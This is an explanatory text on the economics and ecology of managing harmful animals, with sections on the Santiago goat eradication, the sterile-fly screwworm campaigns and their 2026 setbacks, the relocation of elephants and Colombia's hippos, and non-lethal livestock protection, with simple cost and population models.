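Eradicating goats from Santiago, an uninhabited island in the Galápagos, was unusually ambitious because the island covers 58,465 hectares. Cruz, Carrion and colleagues report in *Bio-economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* (2009) that hunters removed more than 79,000 goats in less than four and a half years, at a cost of about 6.1 million dollars. Removing the last 1,000 goats accounted for 2 million dollars of that total.

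Those last goats cost 2,000 dollars each. The first 78,000 cost about 50 dollars each, so the price per goat rose roughly fortyfold.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that a hunter's chance of finding a goat in an hour is proportional to the number of goats left. The cost of each kill is then c/N, where N is the number of goats and c is a constant. Adding up these costs while the population falls from N₀ to N₁ gives approximately

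Total cost = c × ln(N₀/N₁)

The cost of reducing a population depends only on the ratio of its starting size to its final size, so every halving costs the same. Going from 80,000 goats to 40,000 costs as much as going from 1,000 to 500.

Reducing the herd on Santiago from 79,000 goats to 1,000 takes a little over six halvings, and getting from 1,000 to one takes ten more. According to the model, the last 1,000 goats should have cost about 1.6 times as much as all the others together. They actually cost about half as much as the others. One reason is that the model underestimates the early costs, since shooting a goat takes time and ammunition even when goats are everywhere. Another is that the hunters changed their methods as the goats became scarce.

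At first, ground teams with trained dogs killed most of the goats. Other hunters shot from helicopters, which Cruz and colleagues found cost-effective even though local labour was cheap. In the final stage, the team used "Judas goats". Because goats seek company, the team fitted some with radio collars, released them and then shot the goats they joined. The most effective were "Mata Hari" goats, sterilised females whose hormone implants kept them in heat for months, which attracted the remaining males.

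When hunters stop finding goats, they still have to make sure that none are left. Monitoring cost the Santiago project another 467,064 dollars. If one search of the island has a 20 per cent chance of missing a surviving group, two independent searches have a 4 per cent chance of both missing it. Managers have to decide how many searches to fund, since a missed group could eventually undo the whole campaign.

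Politicians may find it hard to defend spending 2 million dollars, a third of the budget, on the last 1,000 of 79,000 goats. But if the eradication had stopped at 1,000, the herd would have recovered. With enough food, a population that grows by 30 per cent a year gets from 1,000 to 79,000 in less than 17 years.

### Sterile insects

Hunting is least effective when few animals are left. In the 1930s Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, began to think about a method that would be most effective at that point.

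Knipling was working on the New World screwworm, a fly about the size of a housefly. The female lays her eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, sometimes wounds as small as a tick bite, and the maggots eat the living flesh. In 1935, fewer than half of Texas counties reported 180,000 livestock deaths from screwworms, as Lozano Carver (2026) recounts in *How history is guiding a U.S. attempt to beat screwworm again*. Knipling helped develop a paste that killed the maggots in a wound, but he thought treating animals one at a time would never control the fly.

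A female screwworm normally mates only once, and if the male is sterile, her eggs do not hatch. Knipling proposed breeding flies in enormous numbers, sterilising them and releasing them among the wild ones. In 1946 he asked geneticists to help produce sterile but otherwise healthy flies, but nobody took up the idea. A few years later his colleague Raymond Bushland showed that X-rays could produce such flies.

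Let N be the number of wild females, and suppose that there are as many wild males. S is the number of sterile males released in each generation, and R is the number of daughters that survive to adulthood from each fertile mating. If females choose at random, a share N/(N + S) of them mate with a fertile male, so

Females in the next generation = R × N × N/(N + S)

Take one million wild females, nine million sterile males and fivefold breeding:

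| Generation | Wild females | Share that mate with a fertile male |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 1 in 19 |
| 3 | about 131,600 | 1 in 69 |
| 4 | about 9,500 | 1 in 950 |
| 5 | about 50 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 6 | 0 | – |

An insecticide that killed 90 per cent of each generation would have the same effect at first, reducing a million females to 500,000. But it would only go on halving the population, so about 31,000 females would remain in the sixth generation, and the last would not die for another 15 generations or so. Sterile males work faster because the same nine million are released each generation and compete with fewer and fewer wild males. The cost per wild fly rises sharply, since the last nine million are released against only 50 females, but the campaign needs only five releases.

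The wild population shrinks only if S is greater than (R − 1) × N, which here means more than four sterile males for every wild one. Releasing three million sterile males would only slow the population's growth, with a million wild females becoming 1.25 million in the next generation. Real campaigns need a higher ratio because flies do not mix evenly and factory-raised males may be less attractive to females than wild ones. Workers releasing flies in Texas aim for at least ten sterile flies to each fertile one, according to Lamb County Leader-News' *Texas utilizing sterile flies to combat NWS spread*.

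### The screwworm's removal and return

In 1954 Knipling's colleagues used sterile flies to clear the Caribbean island of Curaçao of screwworms within months. Florida was free of them by the end of the decade, and in 1966 the United States declared the fly eradicated.

But flies kept arriving from Mexico, and in 1972 the United States had about 95,000 cases. To meet the second condition, the country needed either a permanent barrier along a border more than 3,000 kilometres long or a campaign to push the fly back to a narrower stretch of land, and it chose the campaign. The United States and its neighbours cleared the fly from Mexico by 1991 and then from Central America, country by country. In 2006 they reached eastern Panama, where the isthmus is less than 200 kilometres wide. A plant that the United States and Panama run together bred sterile males, and planes dropped them over the forest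 to stop the fly from coming back north.

The campaign never aimed to make the fly extinct, which would have raised further ethical questions. The fly remained common in South America, so keeping it out of North and Central America meant paying for the barrier indefinitely. This was still a bargain if the Department of Agriculture is right that eradication saved the American livestock industry more than 900 million dollars a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, saving 900 million dollars a year indefinitely is worth 18 billion dollars today.

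The barrier failed in 2023, when Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak. The fly then spread through every country in Central America and reached Mexico in late 2024. By October 2026 these countries had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*).

An infested cow can cross a country by truck in a day, much faster than a fly could by itself. Saltman (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US*, attributes the screwworm's return to organised crime. Brooke Rollins, the US agriculture secretary, blames illegal cattle traffic, along with the previous administration's border policies and its failure to prepare. Democrats blame the Trump administration, which cut the department's staff by a fifth in early 2025 and, according to Lozano Carver, cut money for monitoring screwworms in Central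 America. The original breach happened two years before the cuts, so they cannot have caused it, but they could have weakened the response.

On 3 June 2026 the United States confirmed its first case of the outbreak, with maggots in the navel of a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. The Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) announced the case in *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*. There were fewer than ten cases in August and September combined, but the number then jumped. By mid-November the department had recorded 139 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 53 of them that month, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026). No person had caught the parasite in the United States.

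In October the government also confirmed the first case in American wildlife. Ranchers can inspect and treat their calves, but nobody can do this for every wild deer. Releasing sterile male flies avoids this problem because they find the wild female flies wherever they are. This method ended a smaller outbreak in Florida in 2016 that had mainly affected deer.

This time there are too few sterile flies. Experts estimate that eradication needs 500 to 700 million a week, but in June the government was getting about 100 million, all from the plant in Panama, according to HPPR's *As New World screwworm reaches Texas* (2026). That was enough to hold a narrow strip of Panama, but it is far too few for Mexico, Central America and the American Southwest together. Michael Schmoyer, an APHIS official, told Texas legislators that 100 million "is enough to slow it; it's not enough to eradicate it", as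 Knipling's formula predicts when S is below the threshold.

A renovated plant at Metapa, in southern Mexico, opened in June and should eventually supply another 100 million sterile flies a week. The US government is also building a $750 million plant in Edinburg, Texas. According to APHIS's *USDA Continues To Lead Aggressive National New World Screwworm (NWS) Response*, it should open in late 2027 with a capacity of up to 100 million a week, rising to 300 million by late 2028. At full capacity, the three plants would just reach the lower end of what experts say is needed. At the end of November, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported that a shortage of sterile flies was still hampering the response.

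A male-only strain called NovoFly, developed by APHIS, could help sooner. Half the flies that the plants now release are females, which are useless for eradication. With NovoFly, the same plants could supply twice as many males. In June officials were still field-testing the strain and could not say when the plants would use it.

Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, wants to use poisoned bait as well. Rollins objects that the bait would also kill the sterile flies, but under Knipling's formula this objection is not decisive. If bait killed half of the wild flies and half of the sterile ones before they mated, their ratio would stay the same, and half as many wild females would be left to lay eggs. Bait would undermine the releases only if it killed a much larger share of the sterile flies than of the wild ones, which is possible but needs testing.

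The main obstacle is a lack of factories rather than money. Factories take years to build, and spare ones would have looked like a waste of money while the barrier held. The government has provided $1.3 billion in emergency funding, which is less than the department says eradication saves in a year and a half. Rollins told the Senate that her department needed no further powers.

### China's sparrows

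People have had little reason to regret eradicating the screwworm, which does them no obvious good, but they had more reason to regret killing sparrows. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to transform China's economy, the government told people to exterminate four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. It included sparrows because they eat grain. People tore down nests and shot the birds, and crowds banged pots and drums to keep them in the air until they dropped from exhaustion.

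Sparrows also eat insects, particularly when feeding their young, and some Chinese zoologists warned that killing them would harm crops. The famine that began the following year killed tens of millions of people. Historians have long suspected that the loss of the sparrows made the famine worse, but the Great Leap Forward disrupted farming in so many ways that it was hard to tell.

Eyal Frank, one of the economists who studied India's vultures, examined the question with colleagues in *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025). They used much the same method as for the vultures, comparing changes in harvests between counties with better and worse sparrow habitat. Where habitat suitability was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average county and one in the top sixth, the rice harvest fell by an extra 5.3 per cent and the wheat harvest by an extra 8.7 per cent.

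The government worsened the effect on people by continuing to take grain from counties whose harvests had failed. Frank and colleagues find that mortality was 9.6 per cent higher in the counties that suited sparrows best. They estimate that the campaign caused nearly two million deaths and almost a fifth of the national fall in crop output during the famine.

The comparison between counties is more reliable than the national totals. Sparrows like farmland near villages, and if officials also imposed harsher policies in such places, the estimate of the sparrow campaign's damage would include some of the damage those policies did. The national totals also depend on an assumption about what harvests would have been if nobody had killed any sparrows, but people killed sparrows in every county. Even if the national estimate is right, more than 90% of the famine's deaths had other causes.

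China's campaign against sparrows was a mistake even if it did not kill two million people. Its planners counted the grain that sparrows ate but not the insects. The birds probably helped farmers more than they harmed them. The campaign also shows that people can do a lot of damage without meeting the conditions for eradication. China is not an island, and sparrows survived there, but for a few years there were too few of them to control the insects. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests.

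## Relocation and confinement: what happens to animals that are moved

Conflict between people and elephants in Sri Lanka kills more than 70 people and 200 elephants a year. Some African governments prefer to shoot the elephants responsible. Sri Lanka's wildlife department instead drugs such elephants, loads them onto trucks and releases them in national parks.

Managers tend to move animals when the law or public affection rules out killing them, there is somewhere else to put them, and somebody will pay for the move. Sri Lanka's elephants meet all three conditions. By contrast, hardly anyone would have paid to relocate Italy's 220,688 coypu.

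Wildlife law often requires developers to move protected species off a site, and to pay for the move, before they build on it. Germano, Field and colleagues (2015) report in *Mitigation-driven translocations* that Florida has permitted the translocation of more than 70,000 gopher tortoises since 1989. A single British port development moved almost 24,000 reptiles.

### Restoring a species or clearing a site

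Conservationists who want to restore a species look for animals to put in good habitat that has too few of them, whereas developers, and officials dealing with a dangerous elephant, have an animal to remove and need somewhere to put it. Germano and colleagues argue that this difference affects the results. Animals on a building site have to be moved on the builder's timetable, and managers often release them where the species already lives because they have no suitable empty habitat.

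Restoration projects run on scientific lines succeed about 26 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the species and the definition of success. Fontúrbel and Simonetti (2011), in *Translocations and human-carnivore conflicts*, estimate that moving carnivores that had come into conflict with people is 42 per cent effective. The two figures measure different things. A restoration succeeds if the animals establish a lasting population, but Massei, Quy and colleagues (2010), in *Can translocations be used to mitigate human–wildlife conflicts?*, argue that moving a problem animal succeeds only if it ends the problem. They found very few studies that reported whether it had.

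Germano and Bishop's review of amphibian and reptile relocation studies published between 1991 and 2006 allows a fairer comparison, because it covers both kinds of project. Reptile relocations meant to end a conflict with people failed more often than those meant to help the species.

Later work is also discouraging. *Translocation is not a viable conflict-resolution tool for a large fossorial mammal* (2021) studied Australian wombats, whose burrows damage farmland. *The efficacy of interventions to protect crops from raiding elephants*, a review, lists translocation among the methods that do not work, but it relies mainly on a single Sri Lankan study and so adds little independent evidence.

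Moving carnivores is also expensive. Fontúrbel and Simonetti put the average cost at 3,756 dollars per animal, enough to compensate farmers for up to 30 head of livestock. If only 42 per cent of moves succeed, each success costs about 8,900 dollars, enough to compensate for up to 71 head. *An evaluation of large carnivore translocations into free-range environments in Namibia* gives a lower cost of 5,983 dollars per success, including the cost of failed moves, but still recommends translocation only as a last resort for a few animals of highly endangered species.

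A success rate like this would change the choice in the invented valley from the worked example. Relocation there cost 2.7 million dollars if it worked. If it fails, the valley has spent 1.5 million on the move and must then pay 3.2 million for coexistence, or 4.7 million in all. With a 42 per cent chance of success, the expected cost is

0.42 × 2.7 + 0.58 × 4.7 = 3.86 million dollars

Leaving the herd where it is costs 3.2 million and harms no animals. Relocation would be cheaper only if it worked more than three-quarters of the time.

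### From capture to settling

In some species, many animals die from the stress of capture, according to Massei and colleagues. About 6 per cent of the elephants that Sri Lanka moves die during capture or transport. Survivors are often in poor condition when they arrive. *Memory-Based Navigation in Elephants*, a 2025 review, cites stress hormones up to 400 per cent above normal within 48 hours of a move.

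Managers can release animals as soon as they arrive at the new site, called a hard release, or first keep them in a pen there until they are used to it, called a soft release. Massei and colleagues find that pens, food and shelter can drastically reduce deaths and wandering. These measures also raise the cost, and managers usually give problem animals a hard release.

A relocated animal has to find food and water in an unfamiliar place while avoiding predators and people. Up to 97 per cent of relocated grey squirrels died in one study that Germano and colleagues cite. Relocation can fail even when it is carefully planned. Canadian researchers moved elk from conflict areas to places with good grazing and found that fewer survived there, because predators killed more of them. Among relocated carnivores, people caused 83 per cent of the deaths.

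Many animals also try to go home. Biologists have recorded this in bears, wolves, cougars, crocodiles, eagles and newts. Animals that stay may resume the behavior that led people to move them. Relocated animals can bring diseases to the wildlife, livestock and people at the new site, and health checks are rare.

### Sri Lanka's problem elephants

Fernando, Leimgruber and colleagues (2012), in *Problem-Elephant Translocation*, tracked 12 bull elephants that the Sri Lankan wildlife department moved for raiding crops and houses or attacking people. The department moved two of them twice and one three times, for a total of 16 moves averaging 135 kilometres. For comparison, the researchers put satellite collars on 12 bulls, including ten problem elephants, that stayed in their normal ranges.

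The department released all the moved elephants in national parks with plenty of water and food. People shot and killed two inside the parks. All the others left despite electric fences, one on the first day and the last after 263 days.

The researchers call three of the bulls homers. These three were moved five times between them. They returned to where they had been captured after three of the moves and were heading there after the other two. One covered more than 90 kilometres in 29 days. Five other bulls wandered long distances in other directions, and one of them swam out to sea. The navy found him 5 kilometres offshore, and divers roped him and brought him back. He died six months after his release, when he fell into a well. The remaining four bulls settled near the parks where they had been released, and at least three of them caused further trouble in nearby villages.

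| | Moved bulls | Resident bulls |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 12 | 12 |
| Total time tracked | 4,200 days | 3,777 days |
| Average area used | 1,090 km² | 282 km² |
| Elephants that entered a major town | 4 | 0 |
| People killed | 5 | 0 |
| Elephants that died | 5 | 1 |
| Elephant deaths per year of tracking | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Moving the elephants was meant to protect people and elephants, but it seems to have harmed both. The moved bulls killed people at about ten times the rate of Sri Lanka's adult bulls in general. Fernando and colleagues think they ran into people by accident more often because they did not know the land.

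The sample is small, and officials did not choose at random which elephants to move. They usually acted after a serious incident, so the moved bulls may already have been more dangerous. But it is hard to identify an elephant that raids at night, and two of the moved bulls never raided crops after release, so the department may have caught the wrong animals. The death rate of 0.44 is also slightly too high, because it includes the death of a bull 15 months after his last move but counts only the 17 days of that time when his collar worked. Counting the missing months reduces the rate to about 0.4, still four times that of the residents.

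### The elephants of Kasungu

In July 2022, Malawi's wildlife department moved 263 elephants nearly 500 kilometres from Liwonde National Park in the south, which had more elephants than it could feed, to Kasungu, a much larger park on the Zambian border that had lost most of its own. The department moved the elephants instead of culling them, which was the traditional remedy for an overfull park. The International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW), a charity, provided money and technical help. A year later, IFAW's *Elephants thrive in Malawi one year after mass translocation* reported a healthier elephant population and growing tourism.

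Elephants killed two people around Kasungu within days of the move and a third that September. By March 2025 the death toll had reached at least 12, according to *Malawi communities impacted by elephant relocation considering legal action* (2025) by Leigh Day, a British law firm that represents ten local people. The firm cites Warm Heart, an organisation formed in response to the conflict, which has recorded more than 11,000 people who were injured or lost relatives, crops or property. One of the firm's clients, a 73-year-old farmer, used to harvest up to 35 bags of rice and now has none.

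Elephants have died too. IFAW confirmed that rangers had found five dead in the park between May and September 2024. Daily Maverick's *The curious case of five dead elephants and a vanishing media statement* reports that Warm Heart's informants had counted at least 11 shot or poisoned in Zambia since the start of that September. People shot at least three more in March and April 2025, and Daily Maverick (2025) reported that hungry farmers had begun to butcher elephants for food.

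Leigh Day's clients blame IFAW for going ahead with the move without a suitable fence. The firm sent the charity a formal warning in December 2024 and threatened to sue in the High Court in London. In its *Statement on Leigh Day allegations*, IFAW calls the claims false and unfounded. It argues that the move was a sovereign act of the Malawian government, that IFAW has never managed parks or controlled wildlife, and that any claim belongs in Malawi's courts. The two governments also regard liability for such harm as a matter for the state.

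The toll of 12 deaths does not show how many people would have died without the move, because Kasungu already had some elephants. It equals about 0.017 deaths a year for each elephant moved, which is far below the rate for Sri Lanka's relocated bulls and not much above the 0.01 for Sri Lankan elephants in general. So the Kasungu elephants may be no more dangerous than any others that live beside farms, but there are now hundreds more of them beside these farms, with little to keep them in. Managers can reduce that risk without moving the animals again. In October 2026 they were fitting elephants with tracking collars to see where the herds were (Topola, 2026, *Elephant Collaring To Help Reduce Human-Elephant Conflict In Kasungu*).

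### Colombia's hippos

Colombia has spent 17 years deciding whether to kill, sterilise or export its hippos. The drug lord Pablo Escobar imported four in 1981 for the private zoo on his estate, Hacienda Nápoles. The zoo closed after his death in 1993, but the hippos stayed because they were too hard to move. By 2009 there were about 28. That year the authorities killed an aggressive male, which caused an outcry in Colombia and abroad, and a judge banned the shooting of hippos.

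The regional environmental agency, Cornare, turned to sterilisation. *Rapid population growth and high management costs have created a narrow window* (Subalusky, Sethi and colleagues, 2023) modelled the options for an estimated 83 hippos alive at the start of 2022. Castrating all 42 males within a year would have cost 530,000 dollars, or about 12,600 each, because crews have to catch each hippo, sedate it, lift it by helicopter and operate. The last hippo would have died of old age 44 years later. Having vets kill all 83 would have cost 610,000 dollars, or about 7,300 each, and taken a year.

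The choice between sterilising hippos and shooting them depends on how much harm sterilised hippos do before they die, and on how much people mind the killing. Sterilisation was slightly cheaper in total, so the ban on shooting need not have cost the government much if it had castrated every male at once, but it castrated them far more slowly.

The model also shows how slowly Colombia could have gone and still succeeded. The hippo population grows by 9.6 per cent a year, so R in the formula for eradication is 1.096, and the share that hunters or vets must remove each year is

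1 − 1/1.096 = 8.8 per cent

For 83 hippos, that is just over seven a year, and the full model gives a minimum of eight a year for 27 years. Sterilisation leaves much less room for delay, because a few fertile males can father most of the calves. The researchers calculate that the number of fertile males would have to fall by 93 per cent to stop the population growing. Cornare had castrated ten hippos by early 2023 and 58 by November 2026. Waiting ten years would make the cheapest plans about 2.5 times as expensive.

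Animal rights groups have also gone to court in the United States, where a judge in 2021 treated the hippos as "interested persons". The ruling only helped lawyers question American experts and had no force in Colombia.

Exporting the hippos would satisfy people who do not want them killed, if somebody takes them. In 2023 officials in the province of Antioquia planned to send 60 to India and ten to Mexico, but the transfer did not happen. It would have cost 3.5 million dollars, or 50,000 per hippo, almost seven times the cost of killing them. Martinez (2026) reported in June, in *Escobar Cocaine Hippos*, that the Indian billionaire Anant Ambani had offered to take 80 hippos after Colombia announced plans for a cull in 2026. By September Ambani's wildlife centre, Vantara, had admitted that it never planned to take 80 to India, according to Giraldo Zuluaga (2026) in *Vantara no se llevará 80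 hipopótamos a la India*. Semana's *Exclusivo* (2026) reported in November that foreign governments Colombia had approached were not replying and that there was no money for euthanasia.

Meanwhile the hippos kept breeding. Martinez put their number at nearly 160, while Semana put it at more than 200. Both estimates are well above the figure of about 131 that the 2023 model implies for the end of 2026. Either the population is growing faster than the researchers thought, or their starting count was too low.

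*Two dozen children vs Pablo Escobar's hippo* (Mahtani, 2026) describes a three-ton male hippo that appeared in July in the river that 23 children in Puerto Nare use to get to school. Two of the children named him Selmo. Courts had once protected the hippos from the government, but after the children's parents and neighbours demanded action, a court gave the state 60 days to deal with Selmo.

On 18 November the environment ministry announced that vets would put down ten hippos near populated areas of Antioquia over the next four months, including Selmo. El Espectador's *Diez hipopótamos podrían ser los primeros evaluados para eutanasia en Colombia* (2026) described the ten only as the first that officials might assess for euthanasia. The plan also includes sterilisation, relocation and confinement, and the ministry has not ruled out sending some hippos to India. David Echeverri of Cornare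 told MercoPress that "ethically and environmentally it is the best measure" and that it "had to be taken sooner or later" (*Colombia to euthanise hippos for the first time*, 2026).

Killing ten hippos will remove the most dangerous ones but will offset only six to eight months of population growth. The pilot phase has a budget of 500 million pesos, about 140,000 dollars. Nobody has yet promised the more than 8 billion pesos, or roughly 2.2 million dollars, needed for the next phase. Subalusky and colleagues estimated that killing 210 hippos would cost 1.54 million dollars. Killing them all would therefore probably cost Colombia less than its mixed programme, which will leave sterilised hippos in its rivers for decades.

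### Wild horses in storage

The US government keeps some wild horses in captivity because it has more than it can find homes for. A 1971 law protects these horses on federal land. The Bureau of Land Management, which looks after most of them, says the range has room for about 25,500 horses and burros (wild donkeys), but it estimated in 2025 that there were about 73,000.

Contractors use helicopters to drive the animals into traps, and the bureau offers them for adoption. Those that nobody adopts go to corrals and then to pastures rented from private landowners, where most of them stay until they die. In the 2023 financial year the bureau kept more than 60,000 animals this way. It spent about 109 million dollars on them, or about 1,750 dollars per animal, which was about two-thirds of its spending on wild horses and burros. At that rate, a horse that enters at age five and lives to thirty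 costs around 44,000 dollars.

Moving horses into holding also does little to solve the problem on the range. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2013 that removing horses was helping the herds to grow by 15 to 20 per cent a year, since those left behind had more to eat. New Zealand's possums respond to a partial cull in the same way. Keeping horses in holding uses up money that the bureau could spend on contraception for those still on the range.

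Killing the stored horses would cost a small fraction as much. In 2016 the bureau's advisory board recommended killing or selling those that nobody would adopt. The public was furious, and the bureau refused within days. For years, Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the bureau from killing healthy horses or selling them for slaughter.

Some horses have gone to slaughter anyway. In 2019 the bureau began paying people $1,000 to adopt a horse. The New York Times reported in 2021 that some adopters took the money and then sold their horses at auctions where slaughterhouse buyers shop. A federal judge stopped the payments in 2025.

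The horses that remain in holding get food, water and veterinary care, and many probably live longer than they would on the range. But the bureau castrates the stallions and keeps them apart from the mares, which breaks up the family bands that wild horses live in. Crowded corrals also spread disease, and in 2022 an outbreak of equine flu killed more than 140 horses at one site in Colorado.

### Whose wishes relocation meets

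People who move animals usually say they do it for the animals' sake, but they mostly do not check what happens afterwards. British developers must report to the government when they move highly protected species, yet Germano and colleagues found that half of the case files had no report. Fewer than a tenth of the reports that were filed contained useful information about whether the population had survived. Removal is also often incomplete. In one British study, catching more than 100 slow worms, a kind of legless lizard, hardly reduced the number on the site, so the builders would presumably have killed most of the rest.

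Moving animals out of the way of development can be well funded. Over 15 years, Australians spent about 14 million Australian dollars moving a single frog species for this reason, and about 3 million on conservation moves of all other amphibians. Germano and colleagues ask whether animals moved for development are merely escaping "a socially unacceptable death via bulldozer" and dying out of sight at the release site.

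Fernando and colleagues conclude that public and political pressure drives elephant relocation in Sri Lanka. Taking an elephant away calms an angry village, even if it causes worse trouble somewhere else. People would blame officials for shooting the elephant, but few blame them when a farmer 100 kilometres away shoots it five months later. In the rule for comparing options, H is meant to include both kinds of death, but the people choosing often seem to count only those that they cause directly and that the public will notice.

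Ignorance could explain some of this, because moving an animal sounds kind and somebody who has never seen the survival figures may sincerely believe that it works. But the Sri Lankan results have been public since 2012, and governments still move problem elephants. According to *‘Fence-breaker’ elephant bull moved to Tsavo after farm raids* (Adhiambo, 2026), Kenya's wildlife service captured a bull that kept breaking fences in September 2026 and released it elsewhere in the Tsavo area, partly for its own safety. The bull may do well, and it might otherwise have been shot. Even in Sri Lanka, seven of the 12 moved bulls were not known to have died.

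Some people who move animals do want them to thrive, and this can make a large difference. Developers in California had thousands of kangaroo rats moved off their building sites, and in most cases every animal died within a year. Researchers then ran experiments to find out what the rats needed, and found that although kangaroo rats are solitary and aggressive, they did much better when moved with neighbours they already knew. The researchers used this method to establish five new populations.

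## Living alongside animals that cause harm

The staff of Wildlife Services have helicopters, poison and legal authority to kill wolves and bears, but they let most of the animals they deal with live. In the 2025 financial year they encountered about 28.1 million animals that were causing or threatening damage. They scared away 89.7 per cent and killed 10.1 per cent, or about 2.83 million, according to figures that their parent agency, USDA APHIS, published in September 2026. Of the animals killed, 86.7 per cent were invasive species. In the 2020 financial year, staff killed 6.7 per cent of about 22.5 million animals, and 71 per cent of those killed were invasive, according to USDA APHIS's *USDA Wildlife Services Posts FY2020 Data on Management Actions and Funding Sources*.

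The agency's annual death toll depends mainly on how many starlings and blackbirds it kills. Staff killed 1.58 million of these birds in 2019 and about 845,000 in 2020, and this drop accounts for the whole fall in the toll between those years.

### Starlings and coyotes

Flocking birds also make up most of the animals that Wildlife Services records as scared off. *USDA Wildlife Services Posts Fiscal Year 2021 Data on Management Actions* (USDA APHIS, 2022) reports that staff scared off nearly 25 million animals, about 13 million of them starlings, blackbirds, crows and similar birds. PBS SoCal's *Study*, a critical commentary on the 2015 data, puts the share of flocking birds above 99.5 per cent. It adds that nobody can count a large flock exactly, and that staff may chase the same starlings off the same field many times.

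Mammals fare much worse than the average suggests. In 2015 staff scared off 2,331 California sea lions, more than any other mammal, and killed more than 68,000 coyotes. They therefore scared off at most 2,331 coyotes, and killed at least 29 of every 30 that they either scared off or killed. They treat black bears more leniently. In 2020 they killed 449 and relocated 770. In 2025 the agency killed 61,266 coyotes, 23,421 beavers, 391 black bears and 324 grey wolves, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *“Cyanide Bombs” Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026). The center campaigns against the agency but takes these numbers from the agency's own data.

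Ranchers report losing more than 300,000 cattle, sheep and goats to coyotes every year. Representatives of the USDA's Wildlife Services told NPR that staff kill only when animals prey on livestock. Eisner and McMillan (2024), in *NPR's investigations team looks into USDA's Wildlife Services which kills wild animals*, checked this claim against three years of work records from Montana. They found that staff had killed about 11,000 animals, mostly coyotes, on properties with no recorded damage to livestock. One helicopter crew shot 61 coyotes in under four hours. The records contradict the agency's account, but they do not prove that the coyotes were harmless, because ranchers may not report every lost lamb and some of the killing may have been meant to prevent losses.

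Killing is also cheap for the rancher. Taxpayers provided 52.6 per cent of the agency's budget in 2025, and states, counties, businesses and livestock producers provided the rest. Andrew Bardwell, who helps manage a 35,000-acre ranch in Montana, told NPR that dealing with problem animals without the agency would become "incredibly expensive". The Center for Biological Diversity argues that ranchers therefore have little reason to prevent conflict. NPR calculates that over five years Congress set aside less than 2 per cent of the agency's wildlife management budget for nonlethal ways to protect livestock. The agency may have spent more than that, but it does not track its spending by method.

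### Fences, dogs and flags

Farmers can also keep predators and livestock apart. They can put up electric fences, shut livestock in at night, or raise a dog among the sheep so that it treats the flock as its own and drives intruders away. Some use donkeys or llamas as guards. Fladry, a line of flags hung around a pasture, keeps wolves out because they hesitate to cross it, at least until they get used to it.

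Van Eeden, Eklund and colleagues (2018), in *Carnivore conservation needs evidence-based livestock protection*, combined four reviews that had screened more than 27,000 studies, of which only 114 were good enough for any of the four. Guard animals, enclosures and fladry had worked in several well-designed tests. The tests of killing predators had met lower standards, and *Killing wolves to prevent predation on livestock may protect one farm* reports that most of them found either no effect or higher losses afterwards. Killing wolves on one farm may push the survivors onto neighbouring farms.

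Ranchers surveyed in *Rancher-reported efficacy of lethal and non-lethal livestock predation mitigation strategies* rated trapping and shooting as the most effective methods against coyotes, and guard animals as moderately effective. Ranchers know their own land, but their ratings may underestimate guard animals because they see the coyotes they shoot and not the attacks a dog prevents.

There is also little evidence that non-lethal methods work. *Limited evidence on the effectiveness of interventions to reduce livestock predation* found that only 21 of 562 publications on attacks by large carnivores had evidence of whether any method worked. A proper test requires leaving some herds unprotected, and few farmers want that for their own. To get round this, researchers in Chile working with 11 owners of llamas and alpacas gave each herd flashing lights for part of the trial and none for the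 rest, so that every owner had a turn. Pumas attacked only the unlit herds, but the lights did not deter foxes.

Results also vary a lot from farm to farm. Guard dogs reduced losses by 11 to 100 per cent in an older review cited by *The Animal Welfare Consequences and Moral Implications of Lethal and Non-Lethal Fox*. Electric fences ended jaguar attacks on 12 cattle ranches in Costa Rica, according to *Sixty Degrees of Solutions*. But fences have to be well built, and *Poor construction, not time, takes its toll on subsidised fences* attributes faults in government-subsidised fences to bad workmanship. These methods can also harm predators. In one study of 225 guard dogs, a tenth had killed a predator.

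### Paying for dead sheep or living wolverines

European governments pay about 28.5 million euros a year in compensation for damage by large carnivores, according to *Use of European Funds and Ex Post Evaluation of Prevention Measures*. Most pay after an official has assessed the damage. Farmers often complain that these schemes are slow and pay too little. A study in Wisconsin found that compensation did not make people more tolerant of wolves.

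Compensation can also discourage farmers from protecting their animals. Suppose wolves take ten sheep a year from a farmer, each worth 200 dollars, and a guard dog costing 800 dollars a year would save six of them. If the government pays for every dead sheep, the farmer loses nothing without the dog and 800 dollars with it. If the government instead pays a fixed 2,000 dollars a year for having wolves nearby, the farmer breaks even without the dog. With the dog, the farmer loses only four sheep and comes out 400 dollars ahead. (All these figures are invented.)

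Sweden adopted a scheme of this second kind in 1996 for the wolverine, a large relative of the weasel. Wolverines there live mostly on reindeer that belong to the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. Illegal killing was the main cause of death among adult wolverines. The state began paying herding communities for each wolverine litter that surveyors recorded in their district, regardless of how many reindeer the wolverines ate. Since 2002 it has paid 200,000 kronor, roughly 20,000 dollars, per litter.

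The number of recorded litters rose from 57 in 2002 to 125 in 2012. Persson, Rauset and Chapron (2015), in *Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery*, also followed 95 adult wolverines fitted with radio transmitters. Poachers killed about 8 per cent of the females a year but 21 per cent of the males. Payments for litters would explain this difference, since only females produce them. In Norway, where hunting wolverines is legal, hunters kill the two sexes in equal numbers, which suggests that females are not harder to catch. In the researchers' model, the population grew by 6 per cent a year at the observed rates of poaching. When they raised poaching of females to the male rate, it shrank by 3 per cent a year.

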